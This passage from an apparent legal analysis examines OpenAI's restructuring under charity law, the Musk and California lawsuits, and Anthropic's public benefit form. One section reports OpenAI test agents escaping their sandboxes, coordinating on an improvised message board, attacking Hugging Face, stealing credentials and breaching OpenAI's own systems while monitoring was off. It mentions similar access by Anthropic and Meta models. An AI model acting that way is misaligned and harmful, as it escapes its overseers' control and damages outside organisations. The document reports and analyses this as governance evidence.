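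The critics said no sale price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control, because nobody can buy that much influence over a leading AI company. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the money on other good causes.

OpenAI's lawyers answered a separate petition, from non-profit groups, foundations and labour leaders, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They relied on the Charter's statement that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. Staying there was expensive, with Meta planning to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion. Some investors had refused to fund OpenAI because of its unusual structure, and others had invested on condition that the structure changed. If OpenAI fell behind,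 the lawyers said, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead. They also pointed to ChatGPT, which had more than 500 million users and which anyone could use for free.

The argument from competition depends on the claim that humanity is better off if OpenAI gets to AGI before its rivals. That claim is hard to test, for the same reason that a court could not test the example developer's claim to make the industry safer by leading it. The critics added that OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in being controlled by a charity, and that the plan would remove that control.

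OpenAI had a better argument for lifting the profit caps. It said the caps made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. That might justify ordinary shares, but it doesn't explain why the charity had to give up control as well.

In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. This weakens the claim that OpenAI could not raise money under that arrangement. But the non-profit's control had never been as secure as the critics' letter implied. In November 2023 its board removed Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him after almost all of OpenAI's employees backed him. A board may be unable to use its legal power to dismiss a chief executive if the staff threaten to leave with him.

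### Moving to a nearby purpose

In England the cy-près doctrine lets trustees redirect a charity's property only if the old purpose has failed or become unsuitable, and only to a purpose close to it. American courts apply a similar doctrine to charitable trusts. The directors of a charitable corporation can amend its certificate more easily, but the critics cited an American rule that charities may use gifts only for the purposes for which they were given. They also cited a 1991 case in which Delaware's highest court said that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

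OpenAI's purpose had not failed, so there was no obvious reason to redirect the charity's property. Altman had even said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term. Grants to ordinary schools and hospitals would do little to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Other philanthropy would fit within the non-profit's purpose, such as paying for AI tutors in poor countries or for research into preventing AI accidents.

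OpenAI said it would pursue the same mission in a different way and did not seek approval for a new purpose, so the dispute was over whether control of the company was part of the charity's purpose or only a means of achieving it. If it was a means, the directors had considerable freedom to choose another. The purpose clause doesn't mention controlling a company, and the Charter allows for someone else to build AGI. Both points help OpenAI. But the founders chose a non-profit because they didn't want commercial interests to decide how AGI was developed, and a charity with no say over the technology would have had few ways to ensure that it benefited humanity. The critics had the better argument against the original plan, and the attorneys general took much the same view of control.

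The consumer group Public Citizen went further in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. It argued that OpenAI had been working as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, and asked the attorneys general to reject the revised plan too.

### Who appoints the directors

The restructuring agreements date from 27 and 28 October 2025. OpenAI and California signed a memorandum with binding terms, while Delaware issued a statement that it did not object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists commitments that largely match California's. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

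Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the foundation may appoint the company's directors, and it may also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission clause, sell the business or issue other shares that can vote on directors. These powers come from a special class of shares and last as long as the foundation holds those shares. The foundation's own board decides whether to give them up.

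The foundation can remove directors, but the critics' *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (Not for Private Gain, 2025) points out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can too. Shareholders other than the foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The foundation held 26% of the company when the deal closed. If it voted against removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would have to be in favor, which would be impossible without Microsoft's 27%. Shareholders are therefore unlikely to remove a director the foundation supports, but Microsoft's position could matter in a serious dispute.

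Choosing directors also gives the foundation less control than managing the business. Not for Private Gain (2025), a follow-up letter the critics sent in May, explains that a new director would owe the same legal duties as the one he replaced. If those duties required him to consider profit, the foundation couldn't instruct him to ignore it.

### One mission, two sets of duties

The company's mission must be identical to the foundation's, and the foundation keeps the mission it had when the restructuring took effect. The company must also publish the Charter and use its principles. The critics welcomed this because it revives the promise to help a careful rival, but noted that the Charter is not in the company's certificate, so the promise may not be legally binding.

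On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' interests with the mission and the interests of people the company affects.

The agreement does not fully define a safety question, but it includes every decision of the foundation's safety committee. The term would certainly cover whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. It would not cover the price of a subscription or a decision not to offer the service in a poor country. The critics regretted that the rule probably did not cover lobbying either.

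In the terms of English charity law, the agreement gives the mission priority when directors deal with harm, but not when they decide who receives the benefit. "Benefits all of humanity" covers both, since a perfectly safe AI system that only rich people could use would not fulfil it. If a regulator can secure priority for only one, harm is a reasonable choice because mistakes there could be irreversible.

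### The committee that can halt a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the whole enterprise develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company must sign a contract giving the committee a right of approval and send it to California's attorney general.

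The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives all the information its directors receive.

This is the strongest term in the agreements, because it lets someone with no duty to shareholders say no. But the committee's full powers are described in a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published. The critics also doubted that part-time directors could check thousands of employees without full-time staff.

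Under another term, the company must give the foundation, without charge, the research, models and staff time it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

### Directors on both boards

When the deal closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have one more director serve only on the foundation's board, which would leave six of eight on both. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the overlap avoids "fragmented governance".

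It also means that the people who appoint and remove the company's directors are mostly those directors themselves. A foundation director who thinks the company's board has neglected the mission would usually have to vote against himself and his colleagues. The agreement does require yearly training in the duties of each board, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

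English charities with trading companies have a similar problem, and the usual advice is to keep some trustees off the company's board. The small number of separate directors is probably the weakest part of the agreements. A foundation with most of its directors off the company's board would still have appointed that board, and it could have judged the company's conduct from outside.

### Reports, notice and trust

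The company must publish reports at least once a year that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", but the agreement sets no measure of progress. OpenAI could fill a report with the number of people who use ChatGPT and the laboratories it has helped, much as the Turing trustees chose their case studies, and leave out anything that went badly. Senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of the foundation's mission committee must be available to meet them every six months. At those meetings, the staff can ask about what a report omits.

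The foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a cut in its own special rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general may hire experts to review a proposal that requires notice, at the foundation's expense. Three weeks is short, given that Delaware's review of the restructuring took more than a year. The notice requirement gives the attorney general no veto, so one who objected would still have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

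California relied on what OpenAI had told it, including that the deal was financially fair to the non-profit, when it promised not to object to the restructuring. If OpenAI left out important facts, that promise may no longer hold. Delaware hired its own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis. Delaware's announcement gives no figure for what the non-profit's control or its old right to profits above the cap had been worth.

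Some of the California memorandum has little to do with charity. It opens with OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue in the state, and OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters there. Jobs in California benefit the public, but they are a small part of a purpose meant for all of humanity. English judges refused charitable status to the Oldham enterprise council even though it existed to create local jobs.

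### What the foundation owns

| Owner | Share of the company when the deal closed |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

The foundation's share was worth about $130 billion, based on a valuation of $500 billion for the whole company. In January 2025 the press had reported a stake of about $30 billion, and OpenAI later promised more than $100 billion. The stake grew partly because the company's valuation rose, but the foundation's percentage also increased. The critics put that percentage at between 9% and 19% in January.

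The foundation gave up its right to all profits above the caps in exchange for 26% of any increase in the company's value. Under the old arrangement, it would have received much less if OpenAI became merely a very successful business, but perhaps most of the money if OpenAI built something that transformed the world economy. The foundation's purpose concerns AGI, so the second case matters most, and in that case the exchange looks worse.

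The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. If the company issued no new shares, it would then be worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant would bring, and the old caps were never fully public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair. The critics also noticed that the warrant rewards the foundation for very fast growth, while its safety committee may have to slow the company down.

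The foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on technical work to make society more resilient to AI, but it gave no timetable. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, and at that rate it would need more than 3,000 years to spend $25 billion.

### The foundation's tax status

OpenAI's petitioners also claimed that the non-profit had broken the conditions of its tax exemption because employees and investors had made money from its work. OpenAI's lawyers replied that a charity may pursue its mission through a company that makes private profits, as long as the charity keeps control and the profits serve the mission. They compared OpenAI with Mozilla, whose non-profit foundation owns the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because Mozilla's foundation owns all of its company, while OpenAI's owns about a quarter. California's attorney general had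 already said that questions about federal exemption were for the federal tax authority to decide.

When the non-profit was renamed OpenAI Foundation, some commentators thought it had become a private foundation. The 20% limit on a private foundation's voting shares in a business might then have forced it to sell part of its 26% stake. Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, explains why it still qualifies as a public charity, the status it claimed in its 2024 return. It therefore kept its exemption and its shares. The tax authority has not ruled on whether AGI benefits humanity, and the exemption does not depend on such a ruling.

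### The questions the attorneys general left open

The two attorneys general asked most of the questions a charity regulator asks about property and control, but far fewer about public benefit.

| Question | Settled by the agreements | Left to OpenAI's directors |
|---|---|---|
| Has the purpose changed? | No, and the company shares it | What the purpose means in practice |
| Does it do good? | The company must report every year | What counts as progress |
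| Could it do harm? | Only the mission counts, and the committee can halt a release | How much risk is acceptable |
| Who must benefit? | Nothing specific | Prices, free access and which countries to serve |
| Is private gain under control? | Investors' interests don't count in safety decisions | How to balance profit with the mission elsewhere |
| Is the company's lobbying for the public good? | Nothing specific | What to lobby for |

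None of the terms defines "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI and lists broadly distributed benefits among its principles, but it gives no way to tell whether a benefit has reached enough people. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, mentioned better access to information for underserved communities and faster medical research as examples of benefit, but she did not offer them as a test.

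Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so an official elected by a state of about a million people represents more than eight billion. She can ask whether OpenAI's directors acted loyally and carefully, but she has no obvious way to find out what the beneficiaries want.

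There are good reasons not to write a definition. English judges have managed without one for four centuries, and any list written in 2025 might seem misguided once the technology changed. A detailed list could also turn a state official into a manager of the company. The attorneys general instead made identifiable people responsible for deciding what the mission requires, and ensured that they can be held to account if they ignore it.

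But English judges fill the gap by deciding cases, and here no court has ruled on what would count as benefiting humanity. Even without a definition, the agreements could have required the yearly report to answer a few fixed questions, such as how many people can use the best free model, which countries have no access, what serious harm the company knows about, and when the safety committee delayed a release. The answers wouldn't show whether humanity was better off, but they would give critics something to check.

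### The example developer under the same terms

The example developer's charity already owns 25% of it, close to the OpenAI Foundation's 26%. Suppose the charity also had the foundation's powers and the developer accepted the same terms.

The developer's most dangerous work would change most clearly. If experts thought a new model carried a real chance of an accident that could kill a million people, the directors would not be allowed to weigh that risk against investors' profits, and the charity's committee could stop the release. The developer is under neither constraint now.

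The model reserved for 500 firms would be harder to judge. If the developer restricts it because it could help criminals attack hospitals, the restriction is a safety decision and the directors must consider only the mission. If the developer restricts it to make more money, the directors may give weight to the investors' profits. Most companies in that position would have both reasons, and the agreements don't cover that case. The directors would have an incentive to describe a commercial decision as a safety decision because it would sound better, or to describe a safety decision as a commercial one if they wanted to consider profit.

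The new terms would probably not help the 40 countries without the service. Leaving those countries out is not obviously a matter of safety, and the charity would not have to approve it. The developer could publish a truthful yearly report on its 300 million free users without mentioning those countries.

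## Musk and California against OpenAI: who can challenge the claim

The restructuring agreements let OpenAI's directors decide what benefiting humanity requires, so it matters who can challenge their decisions. In May 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, because he had waited too long to bring it. In November California sued OpenAI over an attack its AI agents had made on another company, but the state relied on laws that apply to any business. No court has decided whether OpenAI is keeping to its charitable purpose.

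### Who may enforce a charitable purpose

Most people who might benefit from a charity have no share to claim, unlike the beneficiaries of a private trust, because the trustees choose whom to help. A child who is refused a bursary cannot sue, since the school never owed her the money.

There is also a practical reason for not letting the public sue. If anybody who might benefit could sue, about eight billion people, including competitors, could take OpenAI's non-profit to court. Charities would spend donations on lawyers instead of their work. English and American law therefore leave such lawsuits mainly to the attorney general, who acts for the public as a whole. The table shows who else may sue, and its last column gives the rules for charitable companies formed in California.

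| Who wants to sue | England and Wales | California |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| The charity's own trustees or directors | Yes, with the Charity Commission's consent | Yes |
| A donor | Only with a special interest in the charity, and with the Commission's consent | Only with a continuing interest in the gift, such as a contract |
| A member of the public | Only for a local charity, if two residents sue together with the Commission's consent | Only if the attorney general lets the person sue on the state's behalf |

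The English exception for local residents would not help anyone against a charity for the whole world.

Someone who gives money to a charity no longer owns it, and under the traditional rule cannot sue over how the charity spends it. But many American states now let a person who sets up a charitable trust sue to enforce it.

Everyone else can only ask the attorney general to act. In April 2025, over 50 organisations asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to halt OpenAI's conversion and protect charitable assets that they valued at up to $300 billion (Economic Security Project, *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta*, 2025). In May 2026, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked him to revisit the agreement he had since made (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Bonta did not have to grant either request, and the groups could not have appealed if he refused.

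### What Musk claimed

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, saying that they had turned a charity he had funded into a business. His main claims at trial were breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had diverted property from its charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. For the second claim, his lawyers pointed to Brockman's $30 billion stake in the company. Musk also accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, of helping them.

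Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's foundation if Musk had won. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit business.

To win on the trust claim, Musk first had to show that a trust existed. A charity can usually spend a gift on any of its purposes, but if the donor restricts the money to a narrower purpose, the charity must keep to it. The Francis Bacon Society, for example, had to spend Miss Hopkins's money on looking for manuscripts. She had written that condition into her will, whereas Musk's lawyers relied on messages from 2015. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes them. Altman had asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they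 should discuss governance, because he did not want to pay for something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" non-profit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely.

OpenAI (2025) asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing to sue and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. The case still went to trial, where OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust and came with no conditions. They also said that OpenAI had spent the money years earlier, and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

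Judging by the messages alone, OpenAI probably had the better argument, because Musk asked for a discussion and did not set terms. But OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation dedicated all the corporation's property to its charitable purpose, whoever had donated it. So even if Musk attached no conditions and could not enforce that purpose himself, an attorney general still could.

The two sides also disagreed about what had become of the charity. OpenAI's lawyers said the charity's stake in the company, worth about $200 billion, made it one of the best-funded non-profits in the world. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, said it was as if a museum's gift shop had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos. His comparison raises the most important question for a charity with OpenAI's purpose, which is whether money can replace control of what it was set up to look after.

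### A claim that came too late

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed on 5 August 2024, so his claims had to date from after 5 August 2021. OpenAI argued that the three years had started much earlier, since his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion deal around the start of 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial because the parties disputed the facts.

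The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that timing was the first question on the verdict form, so the jurors never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether anyone had enriched himself unjustly. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

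OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive, saying the jurors had concluded that Musk held back his claims until he could use them against a competitor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, 2026). Savitt has a point about Musk, who could have read about the for-profit company in 2019. But the verdict contains no finding about the charity. Savitt also told reporters that the jury had accepted that OpenAI is a mission-driven non-profit, but the jurors had not answered any question about that.

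Time limits on lawsuits work badly when a charity changes gradually. Over about five years, OpenAI dropped the promise of openness from its tax returns, created its for-profit company, rewrote its legal purpose and took Microsoft's money. A donor who had sued after one of the early steps would have heard that little had changed yet. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charity's property, which suits gradual change better.

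Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California, but no appeal court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. His chances look poor. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, which appeal courts are slow to reopen. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that appeals over time limits are very rare because the rule is usually clear.

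Even a full verdict would not have settled whether OpenAI's work is good for humanity. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said a federal court might someday hear a case about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial". Her job was to decide what the founders had promised and whether they had kept the promise, which did not require deciding whether the promise was wise.

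### What the trial revealed

The public still learned something from the trial about how the restructuring agreements were working. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, testified that it had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. He said that its requests for more information had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted. This is the best evidence so far that the committee uses its powers. Kolter did not have to explain the reasons in public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the delays prevented something dangerous or only allowed time for routine paperwork.

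In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) argues that the leading AI companies all end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interests, whatever their legal structure. Two formal delays are weak evidence against this. To judge how much they matter, a critic would need to know how long they lasted and what they cost.

The trial also drew attention to directors' outside interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreements' first year, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in Cerebras. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to investigate. Charity regulators routinely handle conflicts like this,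 and they can compare the price with the market without taking a position on AGI. But rules on self-dealing by charity directors usually apply to the charity's own contracts, and OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the company, not the charity, signed this one.

### A year under the agreements

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September. David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined both boards in July. When the deal closed, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Nine of the eleven now do, so Christiano's appointment improves the foundation's expertise more than its independence.

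Not For Private Gain (2026), the group behind the open letters against the restructuring, published a review just before Christiano's appointment. It pointed out that Vélez and Vince run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website. It also found no public sign that the foundation had staff to help it oversee the company, although the foundation had hired people to run its grant-making. The foundation still had no chief executive.

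OpenAI's public defence of the overlapping boards does not address the criticism about staff. The foundation may have unannounced help, since the agreements entitle it to the company's staff and models when it reasonably needs them. But if the safety committee relies on company employees to report problems, it depends on the people it is supposed to check.

OpenAI's first annual report on progress toward its mission was due around the end of October 2026. The company does not appear to have published it by early December, so there are no measures of progress to examine.

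Not For Private Gain suggested eight topics for the report, including what counts as a safety decision, when the committee has used its powers, how directors handle divided loyalties, and whether the foundation would keep its powers if the company sold shares to the public. All eight are about who controls the company. Even these careful critics did not ask OpenAI to report who benefits from its models or who has no access to them. Their priorities are understandable after the events of the summer, but a report covering all eight topics would contain little about the benefit to humanity.

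The critics also compared two of OpenAI's safety documents. Its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, includes a promise to stop developing any model that reaches the most dangerous capability level until safeguards are in place. In May 2026 OpenAI published a shorter Frontier Governance Framework to comply with a California safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. The newer document leaves out several of the earlier commitments and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, whereas the Preparedness Framework also applies to models that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for violating the newer document, which gives it good reason to promise less there.

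### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to cut a model off from the outside world. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step, and some found a way onto the internet. By May, agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages on a board they had improvised.

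According to Not For Private Gain's review, about 1,200 agents were communicating, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Over a weekend they took more than 17,000 actions, stole credentials and copied private code. Agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed the tests three days later, after a repair. OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

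Choosing how to test and supervise a dangerous model is surely a safety decision, and under the agreements the company's directors may consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. But that rule does little good if employees under pressure to finish a test never bring the decision to the directors. Engineers and managers seem to have made the choices in June and July as part of their routine work, and nobody has said publicly whether the foundation's committee knew about the earlier escapes.

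OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained access to other organisations' systems after those companies accidentally left the models outside a sandbox, but the critics considered OpenAI's incident the most serious.

### California's complaint

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation. It issued a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in a state court in San Francisco.

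California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public by saying that it kept such tests under strict control, and of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and he blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

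OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations at trial. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he also said the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. Other companies' incidents support part of that reply, but they do not explain why OpenAI's monitoring was not running or show whether the company told customers the truth.

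Bonta had been more optimistic a year earlier. He said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that OpenAI's concessions would ensure that charitable assets were used for their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized".

The complaint rests on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials stop something that harms a whole community, such as a factory that poisons a river. Neither is part of charity law, and they would apply even if OpenAI had never been a charity.

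### Why Bonta did not rely on charity law

Charity law protects a charity from people who misuse it. A court can order directors to repay money, remove them or make them return to the charity's purpose. Hugging Face has no role in OpenAI's charity, and neither do the hospitals and power companies that Bonta fears future agents could damage. Nuisance law suits them better because it deals with harm to the public, and under it a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests models.

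A breach of charitable duty would also have been harder to prove. Bonta would have had to show what the directors considered and whether a reasonable director could have decided as they did. The evidence is in OpenAI's files, which his office says it has struggled to obtain. To show that OpenAI misled customers, he can compare its public statements with what happened.

The Unfair Competition Law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations. One for each of 80 incidents would come to at most $200,000, while one for each of a million misled customers could come to $2.5 billion. Charity law seldom punishes in this way, because a fine on a charity takes money from the people it exists to help. Bonta's choice of defendants creates that problem, since a fine on the foundation would leave it less to spend on its mission, and a fine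 on the company would reduce the value of the foundation's shares in it.

Other states have similar reasons to avoid charity law, since OpenAI's charity answers mainly to Delaware and California, but any state can protect its own consumers. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, also naming the foundation, and relied on consumer protection and common law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a group of states demanded answers about the July attack.

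Bonta may also have wanted a precedent that applied to the whole industry. When he announced the investigation, he said he was watching whether AI companies complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's report. A ruling about OpenAI's charitable purpose would not affect competitors that are ordinary companies.

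These are good reasons for this particular lawsuit, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's directors put the mission first when their company resumed the tests. Bonta is the only official in California who can ask a court to decide that, and he still could. The agreement he signed is binding, and the Unfair Competition Law lets him treat a breach of another law, including charity law, as an unlawful business practice. A charity case could also win remedies that the nuisance case probably cannot, such as a board with more independent directors, or staff who work only for the safety committee.

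### The English route

In England an organisation has to prove that its purpose benefits the public before it can register as a charity. If the Charity Commission refuses, the applicant can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. When the tribunal turned down the research network on esoteric practices in January 2026, it explained that it makes the decision afresh on the evidence before it, taking the Commission's views into account, rather than reviewing whether the Commission's decision was reasonable. The applicant must show that public benefit is more likely than not, or the appeal fails.

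The network complained that the Commission had registered other bodies with similar interests. The tribunal held that each appeal must be decided on its own facts, so an AI charity could not succeed just by pointing to another AI charity on the register. The tribunal's decision came 20 months after the application.

Nobody can yet show whether AGI will benefit humanity, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. An organisation with OpenAI's purpose would lose an English appeal because it would have to prove its case, while in the United States the uncertainty protects OpenAI because its accusers have to prove theirs. OpenAI would also have faced the question earlier in England, where a charitable company needs the Commission's consent to change its purposes. It would have had to justify the change from funding research to ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, which it made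 in Delaware by filing an amended certificate.

The English system is much weaker once a charity is on the register, because the law then presumes that the organisation is a charity and few outsiders can challenge its registration. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal dismissed an appeal by Mermaids, a charity for transgender young people, against the registration of LGB Alliance, a group that campaigns for lesbian, gay and bisexual people and opposes many of Mermaids' positions. The statute lets anyone affected by the decision appeal, but the tribunal held that political opposition did not give Mermaids that right. An outsider can still complain to the Commission, as the Turing Institute's staff did, but the Commission decides how far to investigate.

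### Challenging the example developer

An attorney general or a regulator oversees the charity that owns 25% of the example developer, but neither oversees the developer itself as a charity. If the developer abandoned its promise to benefit all of humanity, its customers could cancel their subscriptions, but people in the 40 countries it does not serve would not have that option.

A donor who gave the charity $10 million to put the model into rural hospitals could do better than Musk if she had a written agreement. It should state what the money is for, let her sue, and require the money to go to another charity if this one spends it on something else. She would also need to keep checking how the charity spent the money. If it spent the money on data centres in June 2027 and she had three years to sue, she would lose her claim in June 2030 unless she could show that she had no way of knowing.

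The attorney general could sue the developer directly for misleading the public, but only over a statement specific enough for a court to find true or false, such as "We monitor every test of our models." A judge would probably treat "Our work benefits all of humanity" as advertising because it is so vague. The developer would therefore take much more legal risk by describing its safeguards precisely than by repeating its mission.

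## Anthropic: a public benefit company that is not a charity

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has never been a charity, so no attorney general protects its purpose on the public's behalf. Former OpenAI employees founded it as a taxpaying company with investors. But its certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Delaware company law gives that commitment some legal force.

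### Delaware's rules

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's company now is. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules for such companies in eight short sections.

The certificate must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on "1 or more categories of persons, entities, communities or interests", apart from shareholders as such. This test is much easier to satisfy than the English one. The children of one tobacco company's employees are a category of persons, so a Delaware company could name their education as its public benefit. The founders don't have to prove the benefit to an official, and nobody has to weigh it against possible harm before the company starts trading.

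The directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. None of these comes first. Latsonas points out in *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026) that the Delaware courts have not yet defined what the balance requires.

Directors have wide protection if someone objects to the balance they strike. They meet their duty if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. If directors without a conflict get the balance wrong, they have not acted in bad faith unless the certificate provides otherwise, so they usually do not have to pay damages. They owe no duty to the people who would gain from the stated benefit.

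At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement about its public benefit. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. These requirements are more specific than anything the attorneys general required of OpenAI's annual report. However, the board chooses the standards, and the company does not have to publish the statement or use an outside measure.

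Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Latsonas writes that attorneys general oversee public benefit corporations as well as non-profits, but the Delaware rules give them no part in enforcing the balance, and their power over OpenAI came from its charity.

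Suppose the example developer were a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its directors had to decide whether to hold back the model it sells to 500 firms to run six more months of safety tests. The delay would cost $500 million in fees. If the directors read the safety reports before deciding, a shareholder who sued over the lost fees would almost certainly lose, and a shareholder who sued over the decision to release the model would probably lose too. Charity trustees also have wide discretion, but they may not count investors' profits as a reason for a decision.

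### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic accepts in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form allows directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it. In 2023 the company therefore created a trust with power over the board. Its five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. Their recent choices include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

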